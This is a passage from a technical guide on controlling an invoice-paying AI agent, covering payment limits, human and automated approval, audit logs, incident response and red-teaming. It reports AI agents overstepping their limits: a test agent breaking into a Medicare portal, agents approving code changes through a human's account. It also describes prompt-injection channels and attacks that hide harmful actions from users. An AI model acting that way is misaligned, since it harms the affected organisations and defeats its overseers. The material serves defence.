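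1. List the losses to prevent, such as money sent to the wrong party, double payments, leaked prices, and late payments that cause a supplier to stop delivering.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the process, and what information comes back. The clerk controls the run, the agent's program sends commands to the accounting system, and the accounting system instructs the bank.
3. Examine each command, or "control action", for four ways in which it could be unsafe.
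4. Look for the causes of each unsafe case and add a rule that prevents it.

The third step produces cases like these:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Case in the invoice run | Rule that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that is needed | The agent never drafts a payment for a badly scanned invoice, and the supplier stops delivering | The accounting system lists every delivery that remains unpaid near its due date |
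| Somebody gives a command that causes harm | The agent pays for goods that the warehouse returned last week | The match includes the record of returns |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The clerk approves a payment at 9:00, purchasing freezes the supplier at noon, and the money leaves at 16:00 | The system repeats the authorisation check just before the money leaves |
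| A command stops too soon or continues too long | The run fails halfway through a batch, starts again and pays the first half twice | Each payment has a unique reference, and the accounting system refuses a repeat |

An authorisation check can't detect the first case because it only examines calls the agent makes, and the agent never made this one. The table of actions wouldn't reveal the third case either, since the payment was in the right group and the clerk approved it properly.

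The clerk's approval is also a control action, so the same four questions apply to it. She might be on holiday when an urgent payment needs approval, approve a false payment, or approve a payment before its delivery record arrives. An approval might also last too long, for example if she ticks "don't ask again" for a supplier whose account later changes.

STPA takes time, and the result depends on how well the analysts know the work. The manufacturer should include the clerk in the analysis, because the clerk knows which suppliers send corrected invoices and what happens at the end of the month. The manufacturer can start with the few commands that move money or send data outside the company.

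### Limits that work without a person

Ordinary software can enforce five limits on small payments at any hour. The amounts below suit the example:

- Amount per payment: at most €1,000.
- Total per day: at most €15,000, which leaves some room above the usual 40 × €300 = €12,000.
- Rate: at most 30 payments an hour.
- New-payee delay: the first payment to a new or changed account waits three working days, while the program notifies the supplier through the contact details already on record.
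- Undo period: released payments stay in the queue until 16:00, and anyone in the finance department can cancel them.

The delay and the undo period help only if someone can discover the problem in time. A supplier notified of a bank change it never requested has a reason to call. After an instant transfer, the manufacturer usually depends on the recipient's cooperation or a quick response from the banks to get the money back.

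A limit on each payment does little against many small ones. If *L* is the limit per payment, *N* the number of payments the system can make in a day and *C* the limit on the daily total, the worst daily loss is

*W* = min(*L* × *N*, *C*)

Without a daily limit, the loss is simply *L* × *N*. Suppose that every other check has failed and that the accounting system can process one payment every ten seconds during an eight-hour day:

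| Limits in force | Calculation | Worst daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 per payment | €1,000 × 2,880 | €2,880,000 |
| The same, with 30 payments an hour | €1,000 × 240 | €240,000 |
| The same, with €15,000 a day | The daily limit applies first | €15,000 |

The daily limit reduces the worst loss by more than 99%, even though each of the 2,880 payments would pass the check on its amount. It works whatever the cause, as do the access budgets that Parkinson and colleagues propose. They also mention a 2026 design called the Irreversibility Budget, which counts the loss that would remain after each action and limits the total over a time window.

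The €15,000 daily limit should cover any 24-hour period. If the total resets at midnight, an agent that runs overnight could pay out €15,000 just before and €15,000 just after. Five agents with separate limits could lose €75,000 in a day, so the accounting system should apply one limit to all of them combined. If nobody notices the fraud until the supplier's monthly statement arrives, the manufacturer could lose €300,000 over 20 working days, so it also needs a monthly limit or a quicker way to find errors. Payments above a limit should go to the clerk so that genuine suppliers still get paid.

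### How people respond to approval requests

Approval gates depend on a person noticing bad requests, but people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't by itself prove that users were careless.

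Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so employees guarding their company's money might do better. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change that replaces most prompts. But the fall from 17% to 5% fits older research on warnings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people paid limited attention to Android permission requests and grew used to repeated security warnings.

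Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice over other evidence. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in a simulated flight task. Participants with a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Those without the aid did better at monitoring. A clerk who has seen the agent match several thousand invoices correctly faces a similar risk when it presents a false one.

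Anthropic found that people who had used its coding agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and intervening. The data covers one product, and some of the change may come from users adjusting settings they disliked. Watching also suits programming better than payments, because a programmer can stop the agent and restore a file, but stopping it after the bank has paid is too late.

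Rules written in advance may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Policies the participants wrote themselves blocked fewer excessive actions than either approval of each action or review by a model. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached. The manufacturer's table could fail in the same way if one busy employee filled it in from memory, which is another reason to check it with STPA.

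### Automated reviewers

AI companies now offer a second model that decides on most approval requests in the user's place. Anthropic's version shows the reviewing model only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving. It also leaves out the content the agent has read, because an attacker might have planted instructions there. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then looks more carefully only at the actions it would block.

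Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) use a separate agent to review a coding agent's actions outside its sandbox, an isolated area where it can work freely. Their paper, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. The coding agent found a safer alternative to four of the seven refused actions, so only three requests reached a person.

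| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases in which an agent went too far | 17% | 0.4%, measured on 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% (the testers missed 86.4%) | Not reported |
| OpenAI: artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% | At most about 0.9%, if every refusal was wrong |

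The companies tested their own products on different cases, so the table can't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic's 17% is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The reviewer may make far more errors in difficult cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios in which the reviewer missed 81%.

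In Anthropic's experiment, the model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6% and still let 110 through, so a tired second approver adds little protection.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose which mode to use, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

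Both companies still warn against relying completely on these reviewers. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and Trębacz and colleagues say that testers tricked OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. The manufacturer could use such a reviewer for free-text replies, where fixed rules are hard to write. For payments, checking against the supplier file costs less and gives the same answer every time.

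The joint guidance suggests approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, with a person added for high-stakes ones. Using several agents helps only if they fail in different ways, since the same hostile email may mislead two copies of one model. Parisel treats any direct link between two agents as a path for influence in both directions, so the reviewing agent should not take messages from the one it reviews.

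### What an approver must see

In the original attack, the clerk could not detect the false payment from her screen. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people could often tell what an agent had done by inspecting its output and changes, but were less clear about its decisions and use of data. They recommend that permission systems make important actions easier to review, show whether an action can be reversed, and distinguish what the agent is permitted to do from what the user intended.

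For a payment above €1,000, the manufacturer's screen could show:

| Item | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay €14,200 to supplier 1042 |
| Reason for asking | Above the €1,000 limit |
| Account | Ends in 3391; matches the supplier file; last changed in 2023 |
| Evidence | Links to the invoice, order and warehouse record |
| Difference | The invoice is €600 above the order |
| Undo | Possible until 16:00 today |
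| Choices | Pay; refuse this payment; hold all payments to this supplier |

Ordinary software should fill in this screen from company records, because if the agent wrote the summary, an attacker who had deceived the agent could influence what the clerk read. The last row follows another recommendation from Salerno and colleagues, that people should be able to refuse one action without rejecting a whole approach, and the reverse. If nobody responds by the deadline, the system should withhold the payment and alert a deputy.

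An approval should cover only the payment shown on the screen. OpenAI's *Auto-review* applies this rule when a user overrides a refusal, so the permission covers that exact action and one retry, but not similar actions later. Salerno and colleagues likewise warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

The agent must also be unable to give the approval itself. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review every change to its main code. Of the 263 changes merged under that rule, 71 had only an approval that an agent submitted through the technical lead's account, so the records showed a senior employee's review that had never taken place. The manufacturer can prevent this by requiring the clerk to confirm payments with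 a device or security key that the agent can't reach.

People may consider decisions more carefully when they have fewer, larger ones to make. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans because of taste, so the difference doesn't prove that they would notice more attacks. Still, the clerk could reasonably review one list each morning, with unusual payments at the top, instead of 20 separate pop-ups. The manufacturer can measure her attention by occasionally adding a false payment that the system would never execute and counting how many she refuses.

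### Widening autonomy in stages

Staged autonomy means letting an agent do more on its own in steps, with each step depending on its record so far. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to start with lower-risk uses and extend autonomy only as confidence and safeguards mature. It gave no figures for deciding when to extend autonomy.

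*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites one practitioner's rule that a type of action can run without approval once people approve about 95% of requests for it unchanged. Irreversible actions always need approval. The practitioner did not derive the 95% threshold from measurements. It is also a weak test when users approve 97% of prompts anyway, since a high approval rate could mean that approvers have stopped reading the requests.

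Checking results against independent evidence is better. Suppose an employee compares 300 completed invoices with the orders, warehouse records and suppliers' statements, and finds no wrong payment. If the true error rate were *p*, the probability of no errors in *n* independent cases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 cases produce no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, because a higher true rate would produce no errors less than 5% of the time. One error in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and a bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 cases without an error.

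| Stage | What the payment program may release alone | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | None |
| 2 | Matched payments up to €200, at most €2,000 a day | 300 checked invoices without a wrong payment |
| 3 | Matched payments up to €1,000, at most €15,000 a day | 3,000 checked invoices without a wrong payment |

The clerk still handles larger payments. An error rate of 1% on 40 small invoices a day would still mean two wrong payments a week. If these invoices average €300, the expected loss would be at most €120 a day, which the finance department can compare with the cost of the clerk's time.

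The calculation depends on which invoices are checked. Three hundred invoices from one supplier in one format are close to a single case repeated, and a sample from a quiet week misses the year-end invoices. The manufacturer should draw its sample at random from several months and include rare types of invoice. The calculation also depends on the employee catching the errors. If the employee would notice only half of them, a clean result supports an upper bound of about 2% on the error rate.

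Even 3,000 clean cases are no evidence that the program can resist deliberate manipulation if none of them contained an attempt, so this needs separate adversarial tests. A new model, tool or set of instructions can also change the error rate, so the count of clean cases starts again after any such change. The program should return to an earlier stage until the new count is complete, and it should also do so after a wrong payment. The joint guidance recommends continuous evaluation to decide when to reduce an agent's autonomy.

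### What European law requires

Two European laws require human involvement in some automated decisions, but neither covers everything an agent does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

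The article protects only individuals, so paying a limited company's invoice falls outside it. An agent that rejects job applicants or refuses consumers credit would usually fall within it. A less obvious case would be an agent that flags a self-employed supplier for suspected fraud and stops all payments to her, since the loss of income could affect her significantly.

A decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if a person's approval is only nominal. European data protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A recruiter who accepts nearly every rejection an agent recommends could therefore leave the company in breach of the law.

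Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those for recruiting and managing workers, assessing creditworthiness, and deciding on access to essential public benefits, as well as safety components in certain products. Routine invoice payment isn't on the list. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

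Under Article 26, a company that uses a high-risk system must itself assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the manufacturer bought an agent to screen job applicants, the supplier would have to build in the means of oversight, and the manufacturer would have to give its recruiters enough time and authority to use them.

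## Logging agent actions, detecting misuse and cutting off access

A payment can pass every check and still be fraudulent, and the manufacturer may learn of it only when a supplier complains. Investigators then have to find out what the agent did, on whose authority, and whether it is still doing it. An audit log is a protected record that lets them reconstruct the agent's actions and the authority behind them. Many companies lack a complete log. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

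### One record of a refused payment

In the earlier example, the authorisation check refused a draft payment of €8,400 because a forged email had supplied the wrong bank account. The record of that call could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and session | 16 November 2026, 09:14:07; invoice run 4471, call 38 | What the agent did just before and afterwards |
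| Who asked | Finance clerk, staff number 218 | Whose authority the agent was using, and whether she really started the run |
| Agent and model version | Accounts-payable agent, configuration 12; model version of 15 September | Whether the trouble began with an update, and which other agents share it |
| Delegation chain | Clerk 218 → accounts-payable agent; no sub-agent in this call | Whether a sub-agent made the request, and with what limits |
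| Sources read | Email 88213 (untrusted), purchase order 5518, supplier file 1042 | Where the false account number came from, and which other runs read the same email |
| Tool and arguments | Draft payment: supplier 1042, invoice 7731, €8,400, due 30 November, account ending in 9027 | Where the money would have gone |
| Authorisation decision | Refused under policy version 31: account differs from supplier file | Whether a rule stopped the payment or the accounting system happened to be offline |
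| Approver | None; the check refused the call before anyone saw it | Whether an employee had seen the request and missed the danger |
| Result | No draft created; refusal returned to the model | Whether the payment went ahead anyway |

The email and the purchase order stay in their own systems. The record holds their reference numbers and a hash of each, which is a short string calculated from the contents. If anyone later alters the email, its hash will no longer match the one in the record.

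If the manufacturer logged only completed payments, it would have no record of this attempt. The refusal may be the first sign that someone is sending forged notices, and the clerk can use the email's number to find every other run that read it. Refusals can also be mistaken, and Surapani and colleagues argue that a company can't tell which ones are if its system doesn't explain them. In their example, a calendar assistant reads an invitation that asks for the user's salary details, and a check blocks the resulting email. The user can read the reason and confirm the refusal, allow the action once or narrow the agent's permissions.

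Each agent in a delegation chain can sign its own log entry, which makes it hard to deny later that the agent passed on the request. But a signature only proves that someone used a particular key. Surapani and colleagues point out that more cryptography can't prove that a person understood and intended the final action. So when the clerk approves a payment, the manufacturer should also save a copy of the screen she saw.

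### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions

If every agent uses different field names, nobody can search all the logs at once. OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for collecting data about how software runs. It records each operation as a "span", with a start and an end, and links the spans of one task into a "trace". The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the project, declared it ready for widespread use in May 2026 (*Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation*, 2026).

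The part for agents is less mature. An April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool, but it gives their status as "Development", so the details may still change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, found the same status in May and listed changes in every recent release. One release renamed the model provider field, another added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, and a later one required each tool span's name to include the name of the tool.

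OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing software not to switch to the new conventions by default. Two of the manufacturer's agents could therefore use different names for the same field, and a search for one name would miss records that use the other. None of the listed spans is specifically for an authorisation decision or a person's approval, so the manufacturer would have to add fields for these itself.

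Connecting a new agent framework to the standard also takes a lot of engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project is testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. Meanwhile, the manufacturer can choose its own field names, note the format version in every record, and translate the names once the standard is stable.

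### Protecting the log

If an agent can edit the log, it can erase evidence of its own mistakes, and an attacker who controls it can erase evidence of the attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise companies to isolate agents so they can't write to logs, and to hold any log deletion request until a person has reviewed it. The manufacturer can have its host program, authorisation check and accounting system send their records to a separate log service that lets them add entries but not change or remove any, and give the model no tool for reaching that service.

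A hash chain makes later changes visible. The log service calculates a hash for each record from the record itself and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the *n*th record, *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone changes the account number in record 38, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. An intruder who controls the log service could recalculate all those hashes, or delete the newest records and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. The manufacturer can detect both by copying the latest hash and the number of records every hour to a system that a different administrator runs. The chain can't reveal a call that nobody logged, or an entry that was false from the start.

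A complete log is also an attractive target, since it may contain email contents, personal data and credentials. The host program should remove passwords and tokens before it sends a record, and keep only an identifier for each token. For bank accounts, it can store the last four digits and a keyed hash of the full number, which lets investigators find other payments to the same account. An ordinary hash would offer little protection, because a thief could hash every plausible account number and compare the results.

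The manufacturer may have to delete personal data later, and removing it from a chained record would break the chain. To avoid this, it can encrypt the data, store it outside the chain and put only the hash of the encrypted version in the chain. Destroying the key then makes the data unreadable while leaving the chain intact.

### A year of records

Suppose the manufacturer eventually has 50 agents, each making 400 tool calls on each of 250 working days. That would be 50 × 400 × 250 = 5 million calls a year. The sizes below are rough assumptions:

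| Stored for each call | Size per call | Volume per year |
|---|---|---|
| The record, with references to its sources | 3 KB | 15 GB |
| The record and any text that is new in this step | 10 KB | 50 GB |
| The record and the entire text the model received | 100 KB | 500 GB |

The figure in the last row is so large because the text accumulates from step to step, and the log would contain the same email many times. Even 500 GB fits on one ordinary disk, but a company with 5,000 such agents would produce 50 TB a year if it kept everything. Searching and protecting the logs costs more than storing them, and the joint guidance warns that repetitive, loosely structured logs make it hard to find what matters.

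Companies often keep only a random sample of operational data. A 1% sample of 5 million calls contains about 50,000, enough to measure how fast a tool responds, but it would miss most short attacks. If an attack takes five calls and the log service keeps each with a probability of 1%, the chance that it keeps none of them is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. At a sampling rate of 10%, the chance would still be 59%, and only one attack in 100,000 would leave a complete record. Sampling whole sessions instead of individual calls avoids partial records, but a 1% sample would still miss 99 attacks in 100.

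Surapani and colleagues mention recording high-risk actions in full and summarising low-risk ones. The manufacturer could keep the short record of every call, add the full text for payments, outgoing messages and refusals, and keep the text of only a sample of routine reads, though it couldn't recover anything it had discarded after an incident.

### Three ways to detect misuse

The simplest method is a list of rules for events that should never happen in ordinary work. For the accounts-payable agent, the log service could raise an alarm when:

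- the agent tries to change a supplier's bank details
- the authorisation check refuses more than three calls in one run
- someone uses the agent's token from an unfamiliar machine
- anyone uses a decoy password that the company planted and no task requires

Such rules cause few false alarms, but they catch only what somebody anticipated.

Another method compares an agent with its own past behaviour. If an agent drafts an average of 55 payments a day, with a standard deviation of 4, an alarm set at three standard deviations would sound below 43 or above 67. If the daily totals followed a normal distribution, this would happen by chance on 0.27% of days. With 50 agents and 20 measurements for each, the manufacturer could expect about three false alarms a day, and more at the end of the month, when the workload changes. One fraudulent payment among 55 would not trigger the alarm. Neither would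 an attack already under way when the company measured "normal" behaviour.

Unusual use of computing power can also reveal a problem, according to Andrew Tannenbaum, a lawyer quoted in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*. But the joint guidance warns that someone using a stolen agent identity may look normal to monitoring systems until another anomaly exposes them.

The third method compares the agent's account of its work with records it can't influence. Suppose the agent finishes by reporting that it drafted 57 payments, but the accounting system lists 58. The extra draft might be a harmless retry, but if the host program has no record of the call that created it, somebody may have copied the agent's token and used it directly. The manufacturer can make similar comparisons with the mail server's list of sent messages, the authorisation server's list of issued tokens and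 the bank statement.

These comparisons work only if the records come from separate systems. IT Brew reports that Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket suggests having agents write their outputs to a text file as they complete each stage of a task. This helps people follow the work, but an agent that makes an error may repeat it in the file. A model's written reasoning is also incomplete evidence, because it can omit or misdescribe what led to an action.

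Few companies seem to detect problems quickly. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports an October survey by Delinea in which 99.7% of IT and security leaders said their organisation had a formal policy on the data that AI tools may access. Only about 51% of organisations checked access against the policy in real time. Fewer than one in five detected their latest case of an agent exceeding its intended scope while it was happening, and many took a day or longer. Only 36% of IT respondents could always trace access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it.

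Delinea sells controls for this kind of access, so it has an interest in showing that companies need them. Help Net Security also gives no sample size. But the low figure for tracing is consistent with the 28% in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, although the questions differed. Some employees who saw a tool access more than they expected never reported it, so the companies may not know about some cases.

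### Responding in the right order

Suppose that at 10:20 the comparison reveals the unexplained 58th draft. The security team doesn't yet know whether it is dealing with a stolen token, a hostile email or a programming error. It can take the same steps in each case:

1. Stop the session. The team freezes the host program and switches off the trigger that would start a new run when the next email arrives. Asking the agent to stop is unreliable, because the request would be just more text for the model to interpret.
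2. Revoke the tokens. The team disables the agent's identity at the authorisation server, so the agent can't obtain new tokens. It also tells the accounting and mail systems to reject the tokens already issued.
3. Isolate the sub-agents. The delegation chain shows which agents received work from this session. The team blocks their network access, cancels their waiting calls and checks any other agents that used their results.
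4. Preserve memory and logs. The team copies the frozen program's memory, the agent's saved notes and the relevant records before anyone restarts or repairs anything. It keeps the notes away from the new session, in case one of them contains the attacker's instructions.
5. Reverse the actions. Using the log, employees cancel queued payments, restore altered records and correct misleading emails. They shouldn't give this job to the agent under investigation.
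6. Notify those affected. These may include suppliers, customers, the insurer and the authorities. Under the GDPR, a company must normally report a breach of personal data to the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

Responders should preserve the evidence before they reverse the agent's actions, because repairs overwrite it. The one exception is when money is about to leave the company or has just left. In that case, someone should cancel the payment or call the bank immediately while colleagues carry out the other steps.

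Under the joint guidance, organisations should test their procedures for a compromised agent before an incident. The manufacturer could rehearse its procedures one morning using the real agent and a harmless false alarm. It would learn whether the person on duty has the authority to stop the invoice run, and how accounts payable manages without the agent.

### Why access can outlast a revoked credential

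Revoking a credential prevents the agent from obtaining new access, but it may not end the access the agent already has. According to Help Net Security, some organisations in Delinea's survey can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end the session, during which the tool may continue to operate. The reasons vary by system:

| What remains usable | Why | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
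| A ten-minute token | The accounting system checks the signature and expiry time but doesn't ask the issuer | Expiry, or a block in the accounting system |
| An open database connection | The database checked the login only when the connection opened | An administrator closes the connection |
| A session on a supplier's website | The website issued its own session cookie after the login | The website ends the session |
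| A payment in the queue | The accounting system has already accepted it | Someone cancels it before release |
| Data the agent has already read | Using it requires no further permission | The team stops the host program |

The accounting system could reject a revoked token at once if it checked every token with the authorisation server. But this would slow down every call, and payments would stop whenever the authorisation server failed. The manufacturer could reasonably make these checks only for payments and accept short-lived tokens without them for reading purchase orders.

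Access may also remain because nobody removes it. In Delinea's survey, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access at the end of a session. Some organisations wait for a scheduled review, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tool.

Surapani and colleagues also note that there is still no standard way to ensure that when a company withdraws an agent's authority, the withdrawal reaches the agent's sub-agents, pending calls and stored data. The problem is worse between organisations. If the manufacturer's agent has passed a query to a supplier's agent, the manufacturer can't shut down the supplier's agent itself and must contact the supplier.

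### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The times below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

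| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | Access: after failing to obtain non-public data from another health agency, the agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | Discovery: by this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | Notification: OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
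| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security team finds the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness, informs the Australian Signals Directorate at 5:26 pm and takes the portal offline at 6 pm |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it publicly |

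OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the total at 84 days rather than 83 because it dates the access to 18 June, probably due to the time difference.

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The government called the impact relatively minor, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as an outdated system that researchers mainly used for aggregate statistics.

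OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of test and training runs, which it started after the intrusion at Hugging Face. It had evidently kept enough data to reconstruct the agent's actions two months later, but nobody seems to have responded to them in June. OpenAI told the Australian government that, after discovering the breach, it spent the time before notifying them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That might justify a few days' delay, but a short early warning would have let Services Australia close the portal while the investigation continued.

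Services Australia didn't detect the breach. Albanese said an inquiry would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An alert whenever the public reporting page created a file on the server might have caught the test file. The agency's logs were still useful in September, when its security team searched them to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported.

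The email then sat in the inbox for almost 36 hours, and the agency took more than four further days to take the portal offline. A manufacturer could lose as much time if an outsider's warning went to a general address. It should publish a security contact, have someone read the messages several times a day, and decide in advance who may take a system offline before the investigation is complete.

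### Log-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging duties, like its rules on human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems, so they don't cover the accounts-payable agent. Surapani and colleagues note that even systems in a listed field, such as recruitment, can fall outside the high-risk category, for instance if they perform only a narrow procedural task and don't materially influence decisions. The exception never applies to systems that profile people.

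Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the company using the system to monitor it. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the article also sets minimum contents for the records, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

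Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26 places the same duty on companies that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires a company that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

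The Act doesn't require hash chains or any particular format. It also leaves a practical gap if the manufacturer rents a recruiting agent that runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier would control most of the logs. The contract should therefore give the manufacturer access to them, including after the contract ends.

Six months of logs would have been enough to investigate the Medicare breach, but a fraud that an auditor finds at year-end may be older. Keeping everything for longer could conflict with the GDPR, which lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it. The manufacturer could keep the short decision records for two years, for example, and delete the full text of emails and applications much earlier.

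## Testing agents against manipulation

The manufacturer has given its accounts-payable agent narrow permissions, a separate reader for suppliers' emails, limits on payments and a protected log. It doesn't yet know whether these measures work together. To find out, it needs red teaming, which means authorised attempts to find a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's aim.

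### A test of the invoice run, step by step

The testers start by choosing the harmful outcomes they want to look for. For the manufacturer, these could be:

- a payment to an account that isn't in the supplier file
- a change of bank details that no employee confirmed
- a message that gives one supplier another's prices
- a second payment for the same invoice
- the use of a credential that nobody gave the agent

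Software must be able to determine the outcome of each test from the accounting, mail and login records, because the agent's own report may be false. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which most attacks had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and show no sign of it in its answer to the user. Participants succeeded in doing this with all 13 models.

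Next, the testers list every channel through which outsiders' text reaches a model. Some are easy to overlook:

| Channel | Who can write in it |
|---|---|
| Subject, body and sender's name of an email | Anyone |
| Attachments, including file names, hidden text and scanned images | Anyone |
| Remarks on delivery records | Carriers and suppliers |
| Company names in the supplier file | Anyone who fills in the registration form |
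| Descriptions and error messages of an outside tool | The tool's maker, or someone who has broken into its systems |
| Notes saved from earlier runs | Anyone whose email the agent summarised |

The testers then build a copy of the system with the same model version, instructions, tools and rules, but with invented suppliers and fake money. A dummy program replaces the bank, the mail server holds back every outgoing message, and the credentials open nothing outside the copy. If every supplier has its own made-up prices, testers can find any leak of them by searching the held messages. Test agents from several laboratories entered other organisations' systems in 2026, so the copy also needs a closed network and software that can stop a run partway through.

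The testers run a set of invoices without attacks, then run the same invoices with hostile text in each channel. They should try published attacks as well as new ones that they write after studying this agent's instructions and rules. Finally, they score how many attacks succeeded, how many invoices the agent handled correctly, and whether the other controls held. Suppose 200 normal runs and 1,000 attacked runs produce these results:

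| Measure | Normal runs | Attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice handled correctly | 190 of 200 (95%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |
| Model requested a forbidden call | 1 of 200 | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Authorisation check refused the call | 1 of 1 | 39 of 40 |
| Alarm followed the refusal | 0 of 1 | 31 of 39 |
| Harmful outcome | None | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |

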